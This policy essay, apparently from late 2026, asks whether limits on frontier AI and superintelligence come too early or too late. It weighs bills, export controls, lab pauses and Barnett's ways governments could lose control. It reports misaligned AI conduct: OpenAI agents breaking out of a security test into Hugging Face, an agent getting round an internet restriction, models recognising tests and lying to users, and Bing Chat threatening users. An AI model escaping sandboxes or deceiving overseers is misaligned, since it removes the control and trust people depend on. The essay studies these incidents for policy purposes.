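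Federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state ones, would have a much broader effect than a letter. A House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, included a three-year freeze on state AI laws. In June, Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing it.

Companies have also tried to shape the federal rules. Anthropic privately gave lawmakers a draft bill, which leaked. It would have overridden state laws on disclosure, testing and incident reports, let companies pay the evaluators who check their models, and allowed the government to block a dangerous model only in extreme cases. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites the bill as evidence that self-regulation is not enough, since the bill went beyond what Anthropic had advocated in public. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of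 it. The clause letting companies pay their evaluators deserves the most suspicion, because the lead industry benefited so much from paying for research on lead.

The president and the industry also have close ties. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models. When its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November during a security scandal, Trump pressed the board to reinstate him, and it did so within eleven days (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

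### Signs that governments can still control it

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing national security. Anthropic had to suspend access until the department lifted the controls on 30 June. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that both restrictions ended within weeks through informal negotiations, without a new law or a public procedure.

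The June order shows that a government can cut off access to a frontier model almost overnight and that the industry can survive it. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter of the suspension. But the order covered only two models from one company, and customers could switch to older Claude models or to a rival. It also lasted only eighteen days, so it counts as a limit that did not last. A permanent order covering every lab would meet much stronger resistance.

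Computer chips give governments a more lasting means of control. Most of the capacity for making the most advanced chips is in Taiwan, mainly at TSMC. Anthropic warned its investors that efforts to build factories elsewhere may not change this much in the foreseeable future. A handful of companies in a few countries could therefore enforce a limit on training, while a limit on users would be hopeless to enforce.

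American policy on chip exports is mixed. Lau and colleagues report that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. In November the department moved to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in foreign data centres. House leaders of both parties want to add tighter rules to the annual defence bill, which presidents find hard to veto. These rules are meant to keep chips from China, so American laboratories could still buy as many as they can afford.

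Public opinion has moved against the industry. In the November elections the Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. More than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Because the question combined the two, some of those voters may have cared about electricity bills or construction near their homes and had no view on advanced models. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants AI development to slow down, ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash. He cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80 per cent of Republicans, want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He also cites figures showing that 67 per cent think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly.

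The laboratories have also stopped some work themselves. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a July security test that should have kept them isolated. After the break-in, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in training got round a restriction on internet access, and OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models. Reuters reported that month that the company had also shelved the October release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks over the summer.

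These pauses show that a laboratory in a race can stop. But each company decided for itself when to pause and what counted as safe enough to resume. OpenAI still released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in October. The biologists of 1974 also paused voluntarily, but at their request a public body wrote rules in the meantime.

### The limits in force

| Rule | Start | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | Requires makers of the largest models to test them, reduce risks and report serious incidents |
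| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Makes similar demands |
| Illinois law on frontier developers | Not yet in force | Requires independent audits |
| American chip export controls | 2022, often revised | Restrict sales of advanced chips to China |
| Pentagon exclusion of Anthropic | March 2026 | Keeps Claude out of military supply chains |

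The European Commission has the strongest powers on paper. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information from companies that make general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and order the companies to restrict or withdraw them. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. American state laws mostly require disclosure. A developer that publishes its plan and reports its accidents may train a model of any size, so these laws barely count as limits, though the disclosures could provide evidence for a stricter law.

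The White House accord of 29 September is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The Associated Press reported that month that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Ramzanali and Lenhart see a related problem in a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an industry body modelled on the one that supervises American stockbrokers. They argue that the stockbrokers' body works because it enforces laws passed by Congress and answers to a government agency, and that AI has neither.

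### What the appeals to slow down produced

Wiblin thinks the Hugging Face break-in and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone, did the most to build support for action in Congress. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, that companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic immediately committed to hosting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown.

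By early December no government had ordered a slowdown and the companies had not agreed on one. Part of the reason is in Anthropic's prospectus. According to the commentator thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company will accept the evaluators but will not slow down unless its rivals do. It also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors with little human work. Companies must disclose such risks to investors, so the wording is cautious by design. Amodei asked for a collective slowdown while his company promised investors it would keep up, and both positions make sense if nobody will stop alone. In 1949 Fermi and Rabi hoped that a mutual pledge would solve the same problem with the hydrogen bomb.

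The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the European threshold. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the California and New York laws. State rules that protect children would stay in force.

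Trahan is now rewriting the bill. Her version would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one, and would require developers to disclose recursive self-improvement and submit to audits of it. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Neither chamber has passed the bill. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House that Democrats control.

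Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Even if every Democrat voted to override a veto of a strict AI law, 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join them. Trump opposes slowing frontier AI, so Wiblin thinks Congress could override him on strict rules only after another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack. Measures with support in both parties, such as whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports, have a better chance. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus to help write them.

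### Where AI stands on the three markers

| At the time of the limit | Recombinant DNA, 1976 | Leaded petrol, 1973 | CFCs, 1987 | Frontier AI, December 2026 (no comparable limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | One new company | Refineries built around the additive | Sales of about $2.7 billion a year | Sales of about $27 billion a quarter at two companies |
| Users | Research laboratories | Most American drivers | Households, through refrigerators and foam | 1.2 billion a week for ChatGPT alone |
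| Armed forces | Secret Soviet weapons research | Little dependence for cars | More on related halons than on CFCs | American forces use it in operations |
| Substitute | Weakened bacteria | Unleaded petrol | In development | Older models, for many tasks |
| Evidence of harm | Almost none | Disputed | Ozone loss measured, cause suspected | Break-ins by AI agents; catastrophe disputed |

The industry marker is clearly present. Anthropic and OpenAI alone sell far more than the whole CFC trade did, even after adjusting for inflation, and the chip and cloud companies behind them have committed much more money. Mass use is also present, since many people use frontier AI and some firms and professions would suffer serious losses without it. The military marker is the weakest of the three, although American forces are moving quickly towards meeting it.

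People who agree on these facts still disagree about how entrenched AI is, partly because they mean different things by "AI". It can mean chatbots and coding tools in general, which hundreds of millions of people would fight to keep, or the newest model, which came out months ago and whose withdrawal in June most people hardly noticed. AI can be entrenched in the first sense and not in the second. The older cases include nothing quite like this. A ban on leaded petrol, for example, could not leave drivers with an earlier version to use, as withdrawing the newest model does.

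The $895 billion of commitments can also be read as evidence of how much depends on AI, as an investor might see it, or of how much depends on a forecast, as a sceptic might. WGCU reports that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index had fallen more than 11 per cent between early October and Anthropic's listing, amid fears of an AI bubble. If the forecast is wrong, the industry might shrink without lawmakers imposing any limits. Lawmakers would then face a weaker opponent, but they might also hesitate to add to the losses of everyone whose savings had gone into the industry.

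The hardest disagreement is about rivalry, which the three markers do not measure. Fear of the Soviet Union was enough to defeat the 1949 advice against the hydrogen bomb. Trump's government has shown that it can suspend a model within days when it sees a threat to national security, yet it opposes rules that would slow the American laboratories as a group. Wiblin expects public pressure to change its position after the next serious incident. If leaders instead see such an incident as proof of the technology's power, they may speed up, as Britain did after the Frisch-Peierls memorandum in 1940.

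## Is it still early for AI systems that do not exist yet?

Superintelligence, meaning AI that would greatly exceed human ability in almost every field, is at an early stage by all three markers. Nobody has built it, so it has no users or revenue, and no armed force depends on it. A ban today would be pre-emptive, so nobody would lose anything they already have. Chatbots and coding agents could stay on sale, much as armies kept their laser rangefinders when they gave up blinding lasers.

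*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a statement that tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025. The signatories wanted a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported it.

If we judge a warning's timing by the technology it asks people to limit, then a call in 2026 to ban superintelligence is early, while a call to ban frontier AI is late. But being early helps campaigners only if a law can distinguish superintelligence from frontier AI, and if few people already have a stake in superintelligence.

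### Demand before the product exists

The three markers do not capture demand for something that does not exist yet, as with the hydrogen bomb in 1949, and superintelligence already has powerful supporters. President Trump told the United Nations in September, "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

That remark is weaker evidence than it looks. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that in the same speech Trump ordered officials to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because he thought "artificial" sounded fake. He seemed unaware that "superintelligence" already had a narrower meaning. He clearly wants to beat China at AI, but he may have no view on machines that surpass people at everything.

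The commercial stake is clearer. The companies that sell chatbots would build superintelligence with the same chips, data centres and investors' money, and they have committed money on the assumption that their models will keep improving. A ban on superintelligence would not affect this year's sales, but it would remove part of the reason for those investments. The size of that part depends on whether investors expect superintelligence or only better coding agents, and no company reports the two separately.

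Some people whom a ban would restrict support it. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed a ban, though their employers have not. On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The biologists of 1974 had asked a public body for rules, but Altman and Brockman proposed no role for government and no enforcement, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, a newsletter for technology investors.

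### Where the line would go

The most natural way for a law to define superintelligence is by what the system can do, but today's models differ from it only by degree. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced their bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September. On the same day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which Brockman said might qualify as artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most fields (Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026)).

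The legality of a model like Astra could depend on a single word. The one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only systems that exceed human performance across most domains. Astra could arguably fall under the summary's wording but not the press release's. Developers also learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, so they cannot use a rule about abilities to decide in advance which training runs to cancel.

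Training computation avoids that problem, because a company knows how much it will use before it starts. But no amount marks where superintelligence begins. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would stop training at 10²⁴ operations, and the Sanders–Casar bill reportedly sets its threshold at 10²⁵. An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938 of 2025, uses 10²⁶, according to the legislative website Congress Docket. The highest figure is a hundred times the lowest, which shows how little anyone knows about where the danger starts.

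A rule could instead restrict what people do with a model, especially using it to build its successor. Many researchers fear recursive self-improvement more than any other route to superintelligence. But companies already use AI for part of the work of building new models. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. A rule would have to separate AI that assists researchers from AI that replaces them, and a company could move gradually from one to the other without an obvious step.

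Each kind of line therefore has its own weakness. A computation threshold is crude, but officials can check it and it leaves existing models in use. It is probably the best way for the law to distinguish superintelligence from the products people depend on.

### What governments would need in order to stop it

In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks whether governments would still be able to restrain AI if they decided to. He calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, could greatly help to build a model that could, or could be modified to do either.

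He argues that governments have to prevent the training of such models because controlling them afterwards is far harder. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but a few chips can run it. The largest freely available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also leaves copies on many chips, and nobody has found a way to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone.

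Barnett builds on the draft by Scher and colleagues. Governments would ban training above a threshold, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that weakened these controls. People could go on using today's models. This would require several abilities that governments could lose:

| Ability | How governments could lose it | Barnett's view of reversing the loss |
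|---|---|---|
| Finding chips already sold | Smuggling, sales to many small buyers, secret stockpiles | Difficult |
| Tracking new chips | More countries make them, or somebody invents an easier method | Difficult |
| Seeing what monitored chips are doing | Operators learn to deceive the monitors | Possible |
| Relying on a computation threshold | Companies train one model across many small sites | Difficult |
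| | Algorithms improve, or a new kind of AI needs less computation | Almost impossible |
| Restricting research | Researchers move abroad, or states hide their programmes | Difficult |
| Keeping dangerous models out of circulation | Somebody trains one, publishes it, or releases one that spreads by itself | Almost impossible |
| Keeping political support at home | Society comes to depend on AI | Difficult |
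| | AI companies gain influence | Possible |
| Getting other states to cooperate | Rivals refuse inspections, or doubt that anyone will punish cheating | Possible |
| | War, or a world with more centres of power | Difficult |

Better algorithms make a computation threshold less effective over time, even if nobody breaks the rules. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ operations to train today. At the slow rate, developers could train it with 10²⁴ in a little over six years, and at the fast rate in about twenty months. To keep a fixed threshold effective, a government would have to restrict research on algorithms as well, which is much more intrusive than counting chips. If AI systems could do that research, tracking human researchers would no longer be enough.

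Under Barnett's ratings, "late" means something different for superintelligence. He thinks society's dependence on AI, the kind of entrenchment Collingridge described, would be difficult but not almost impossible to reverse. Governments removed lead from petrol after decades of dependence. But they could not recall a dangerous model once people had copied it, so control could become impossible before superintelligence had any customers. Mirror bacteria could also become impossible to control before they had any customers.

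The ratings are Barnett's own judgments, and his institute advocates a halt. The physical facts behind them are easier to check. Chip production is still concentrated, and relatively few large data centres hold most of the computing power. But the number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, and frontier companies keep publishing better ways to train a model across distant sites.

Barnett's recommendations would not stop anyone from training a model today. He wants governments to find existing chip stockpiles, require new chips to report their location, and keep chip-making equipment out of countries unlikely to cooperate. Small buyers would rent computing power from large data centres instead of owning chips. Developers would have to report their models' abilities and any serious incidents. He admits that nobody can say where the points of no return are, and he treats this as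 a reason to start early.

### Three proposals and what each would prohibit

In late 2025 Scher and colleagues proposed an international agreement. Sanders and Casar introduced their bill in September 2026. On 30 November Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a waiting period as part of an outline for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

| | Draft agreement | Sanders–Casar bill | Amodei's waiting period |
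|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent or long-term ban | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research towards superintelligence | Developing or deploying superintelligence | None |
| Temporary ban | None | Developing advanced AI until a new agency has rules | Using a new frontier model to improve later ones for 60 to 90 days |
| Existing chatbots | Stay in use | Probably stay in use | Stay in use |
| Status in December 2026 | No government has adopted it | In committee | No bill contains it |

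The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require officials to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The upper limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using it, but nobody could train a new model on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

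Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip does roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a group of sixteen would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. But a hundred hidden groups, linked efficiently, could reach the upper threshold in about a week, which is why Barnett worries about training across many sites.

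The United States and China would lead the coalition and could each verify the other's compliance. They would pressure other countries with sanctions and, if necessary, disrupt attempts to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last until the safety problem is solved, which could take decades. They concede that it would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, exposing some secrets to inspectors and creating openings for authoritarian abuse. They also say the political will for it does not exist.

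Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that the Sanders–Casar bill's temporary pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The EU uses the same threshold, but the American bill would stop development above it until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing advanced models and get approval before deploying them.

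The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) concludes that it would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. But Scher and colleagues note that some models on sale already lie to their users, so a strict reading of "deceive humans" could cover them, which would make the bill less of a pre-emptive ban.

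Under the bill, an individual could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as forced and permanent dissolution. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse in January unless its sponsors reintroduce it. Democrats will then control Congress, but the backlash against the industry may not lead to votes for a ban. Landes notes that local voters passed about 33 of some 45 measures to restrict data centres in November, mainly over electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

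Amodei's proposal would make a company wait before using a new frontier model for research on more capable successors, but would not stop it from training or selling any model. The wait is meant to give people time to study each model before it helps make the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, which exempts safety research.

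The delay would be shorter than the wait, because the previous model could keep working in the meantime. Suppose each model does research twice as fast as the one before. During a 90-day wait, the older model does what the new one would have done in 45 days, so the next model arrives 45 days late. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that runaway self-improvement would pass through six more generations of Claude. On that assumption the total delays would be:

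| Wait after each model | Delay over six generations |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 42 days |
| 60 days | 180 days |
| 90 days | 270 days |

Häggström calls the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate, and the arithmetic supports him. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety group, thinks that even Amodei's longer waits are too short, according to Common Dreams (2026). The strongest part of Amodei's essay is his proposal for an agency that could block a release or a training run if a model's safeguards were inadequate for its abilities. Parekh likens this to a licence to train. Amodei prefers it to a cap on computing power, partly because it rewards companies for making their models safer. But the agency would have to be able to tell how dangerous a model is, and Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that nobody can do that reliably. They fear that companies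 would continue to take the same risks with official approval.

### The case against acting now

Opponents of early rules can argue that nobody knows what superintelligence would look like, so any rule against it will probably forbid something useful or miss the real danger, as the EU's 2021 draft law missed general-purpose models. A mistaken ban could also do serious harm. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father had died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right, a halt lasting decades would lead to many preventable deaths.

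His company sells AI, so he has a commercial interest in the forecast, and researchers could still use existing models under all three proposals. But the objection is strong against the draft agreement's low threshold, because models several times above it have been in use since 2025 without causing a catastrophe. It is much weaker against tracking chips or reporting incidents, which governments could drop with little loss if the danger proved imaginary.

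**Capture by incumbents.** In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI at the time, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to capture its regulators. On this view, established companies exaggerate distant dangers to obtain rules that only they can afford to follow. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, made a similar objection to Amodei's latest essay, arguing that regulation would let laboratories with large legal teams write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also said Amodei had planned how to control AI but not how to control the officials who would have the power to shut it down. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent secretive decisions, though that would not by itself keep officials independent of the industry.

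Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, suspects the opposite: that Anthropic wants weak rules so that it can race ahead. He points out that the only federal bill Anthropic has promoted is the leaked draft, which gave the government little power to block models. The draft supports Bullock's view better than Sacks's, because a company trying to burden its rivals with regulation would have asked for stricter federal powers. But both charges could be partly true, since a bill can be too weak to slow the leaders and still too expensive for a start-up.

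Outright bans are harder for incumbents to capture, because bans stop them too. But the draft agreement would still give them an advantage, because companies that had already trained models above 10²⁴ operations could keep selling them, and no newcomer could legally train a rival on the same scale.

Competition with China is the objection that most resembles the reasoning behind the hydrogen bomb, and Amodei accepts it. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". According to Freedom Bunker, he thinks American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

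In the six-generation example, waiting periods of 60 to 90 days would set American companies back six to nine months, most or all of their lead, unless China adopted the same rule. It would therefore be hard for one country to sustain a wait long enough to matter. Amodei's own company faces a smaller version of this problem. It has put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and paused general releases of new frontier models, while Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

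Eli Lifland, also of the AI Futures Project, reaches a different conclusion about the short American lead in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the lead could provide, so safety requires a deal with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing.

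The main question is whether each government could check that the other had stopped. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Missiles are easier to count than research projects, though, and a state may refuse to let inspectors into a military data centre even if it has nothing to hide. In September the United States and China agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, has called for an agreement on basic inspections.

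## When should one act if it is too early to know and soon too late?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy that closely resembles the Collingridge dilemma. Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. The report, which governments commissioned at a summit in 2023 and more than 100 experts worked on, recommends no policies.

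Rules can become entrenched, just as Collingridge worried technologies would. Once companies have hired staff to comply with a rule and auditors have built a business on it, few of them want it changed, even if it doesn't address the danger.

Bengio and colleagues say evidence about AI arrives slowly because developers have an incentive to keep important information to themselves, test results do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The evidence also goes out of date quickly. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities to escape everyone's control. Five months later OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and into Hugging Face. OpenAI regained control of them, so the judgement may still have been right, but anyone relying on it in August would have missed the most relevant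 case.

### How much evidence is enough?

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. He argued that rules must rest on empirical evidence. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties.

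Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that too high a standard of proof can block the rules that would produce evidence. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and opponents of climate policy later made similar arguments. A record of success can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth, and those successes led engineers to neglect safety warnings.

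Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is the first type and requiring nutrition facts on the label is the second. They accept that poor scientific understanding can justify postponing a ban. But they think this lack of understanding strengthens the case for registration, risk assessments and incident reports, which cost little and give governments information they lack.

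Voluntary disclosure does not supply the missing information. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing an account of what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opponent could use the documents in court. A legal duty to keep records removes that option. Casper and colleagues listed 15 measures of this kind and found that by February 2025 the European Union had adopted nine fully and five partly. Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a government institute that studies AI.

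The other side of the dispute is closer to this position than its slogan suggests. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue that policy should both rest on evidence and speed up its production, and they treat disagreement among experts as a reason to investigate further. Casper and colleagues had criticised an earlier statement by much the same group that "highly committal" policy needs strong evidence. They also found that five of the statement's seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to AI companies. The history of research on lead gives readers a reason to want to know about such ties, though they do not make the argument wrong.

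The two sides still disagree about whether to impose strict limits to prevent harms that nobody can observe before they happen. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, say that any probability assigned to the risk from human-level AI is meaningless because there are no past data to check it against. A simple calculation shows how much the decision depends on that probability and how much on something else.

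### A worked example

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a technology will do harm worth 1,000. A limit now costs 50 and prevents the harm. If the government waits, it learns the truth. If the technology proves harmful, a late limit costs 200, because people have come to depend on it, and works with probability *q*. The expected cost of waiting is therefore

0.1 × (200 + 1,000 × (1 − *q*))

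| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never limit the technology | 100 |
| Limit it now | 50 |
| Wait, if a late limit works 9 times in 10 | 30 |
| Wait, if it works 7 times in 10 | 50 |
| Wait, if it works 5 times in 10 | 70 |
| Spend 10 now to raise *q* from 0.5 to 0.9, then wait | 40 |

The evidence of danger is the same in every row. Whether the government should wait depends on how well a late limit would work, and the break-even point is *q* = 0.7.

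The same calculation gives the probability of harm needed to justify a limit. If *q* is 0.5, limiting the technology now is better than waiting whenever the chance of harm exceeds about 7 per cent (50 ÷ 700). If *q* is 0.9, the chance has to exceed about 17 per cent (50 ÷ 300). This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor, since officials need only judge whether the probability is above or below the threshold, but it doesn't help much when one expert estimates 1 per cent and another 50.

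If *q* starts at 0.5, spending 10 to make a late limit more likely to work gives the lowest total. But if that measure raised *q* only to 0.7, the total would be 60, and the government would do better to impose the limit at once. An industry that wants to avoid a limit can offer a weak preparatory measure instead, so officials need a way to check that the measure keeps a late limit feasible.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that the case for strong intervention can weaken with time, even as evidence improves. Closing a border is most effective before a disease has arrived, when officials know least about it. In the example, *q* falls with delay. Once it drops below 0.2, a limit costs more than the harm it is expected to prevent, and the government would be right to do nothing.

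### What the example leaves out

The figure of 50 for an early limit has to include the benefits people lose, which are easy to underestimate when no one has used the technology yet. If counting them added 30, the figure would be 80, and waiting would be better even with *q* at 0.5.

The example also assumes that an early limit always works. If it failed one time in five, its expected cost would rise from 50 to 70, the same as the expected cost of waiting when *q* is 0.5. The Hague declarations on gas and balloons failed within sixteen years, so a failure rate of one in five may be too low.

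Waiting does not always reveal whether a technology is harmful, either, as the long dispute over leaded petrol showed. Suppose that officials recognise harm only half the time. The loss from waiting is then 65, even if a late limit works nine times in ten, because officials never limit half of the harmful technologies.

Some knowledge comes only from use, and a total ban prevents people from gaining it. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by doing, which risks spreading something dangerous, from learning by waiting, which delays the benefits. Giving a product to more people will not reveal a side effect sooner if it takes ten years to appear, and extending a small trial will not reveal a fault that affects one user in a million.

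Time can also make a technology safer, if researchers use it well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an economics paper, assumes that developers build safety knowledge with the same computing power that advances their models, and that nobody knows how productive safety research will be. A ceiling on risk therefore leaves the release date uncertain, while a deadline leaves the risk uncertain.

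The example's largest omission is losses that nobody can recover from. It treats a 10 per cent chance of losing 1,000 as equivalent to losing 100, but few people would judge a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe that left no one to learn from it in the same way. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson warns that late regulation of pollution succeeds only if the environment can withstand the delay and nothing collapses suddenly in the meantime.

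### Collingridge's remedies

The example also treats an early limit as permanent. Suppose instead that the government could lift the limit if it learned that the technology was harmless, and that this reduced the limit's cost in that case from 50 to 20. The expected cost would then be 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 50 = 23, lower than that of any choice in the table.

Economists call the value of keeping such choices open quasi-option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that it is positive when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, according to *Metis AI* (2026), a paper on tasks that resist automation. The argument favours the choice whose mistakes are easier to correct, which is not always the more cautious one. Nobody can recall a published AI model, but a ban that closes companies and scatters their researchers is also hard to undo.

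Collingridge built his answer to the dilemma on this idea. He thought that people would go on making mistakes about technology, so they should choose technologies and policies whose mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to put right. Genus and Stirling describe several pieces of advice that follow:

- Keep several technical options alive, so that society does not rely on one.
- If nobody knows what correcting a mistake would cost, prefer options with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if they turn out badly.
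- Build many small units in preference to a few large ones.
- Move in small steps, and avoid decisions that cannot be taken that way.
- Keep watching technologies that are already entrenched, and be ready to reverse old commitments.

An electricity company that needs 1,000 megawatts could order one large reactor or twenty small plants of 50 megawatts each. If the first three small plants disappoint, it can cancel the other seventeen, an option it wouldn't have with the reactor. The small plants will probably produce more expensive electricity, but Collingridge thought the flexibility was worth the extra cost. He also thought that governments should not use subsidies or tax breaks to promote a favoured technology, because this removes the alternatives.

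Collingridge's political advice is less convincing. He wanted different interest groups to share power over technology, each with a veto. Genus and Stirling object that he never explained who counts as affected by a technology, or how weaker groups could influence stronger ones. A veto also protects anyone who profits from the status quo. In 1925 the Ethyl Corporation could have used one to stop a ban on leaded petrol without paying for any research.

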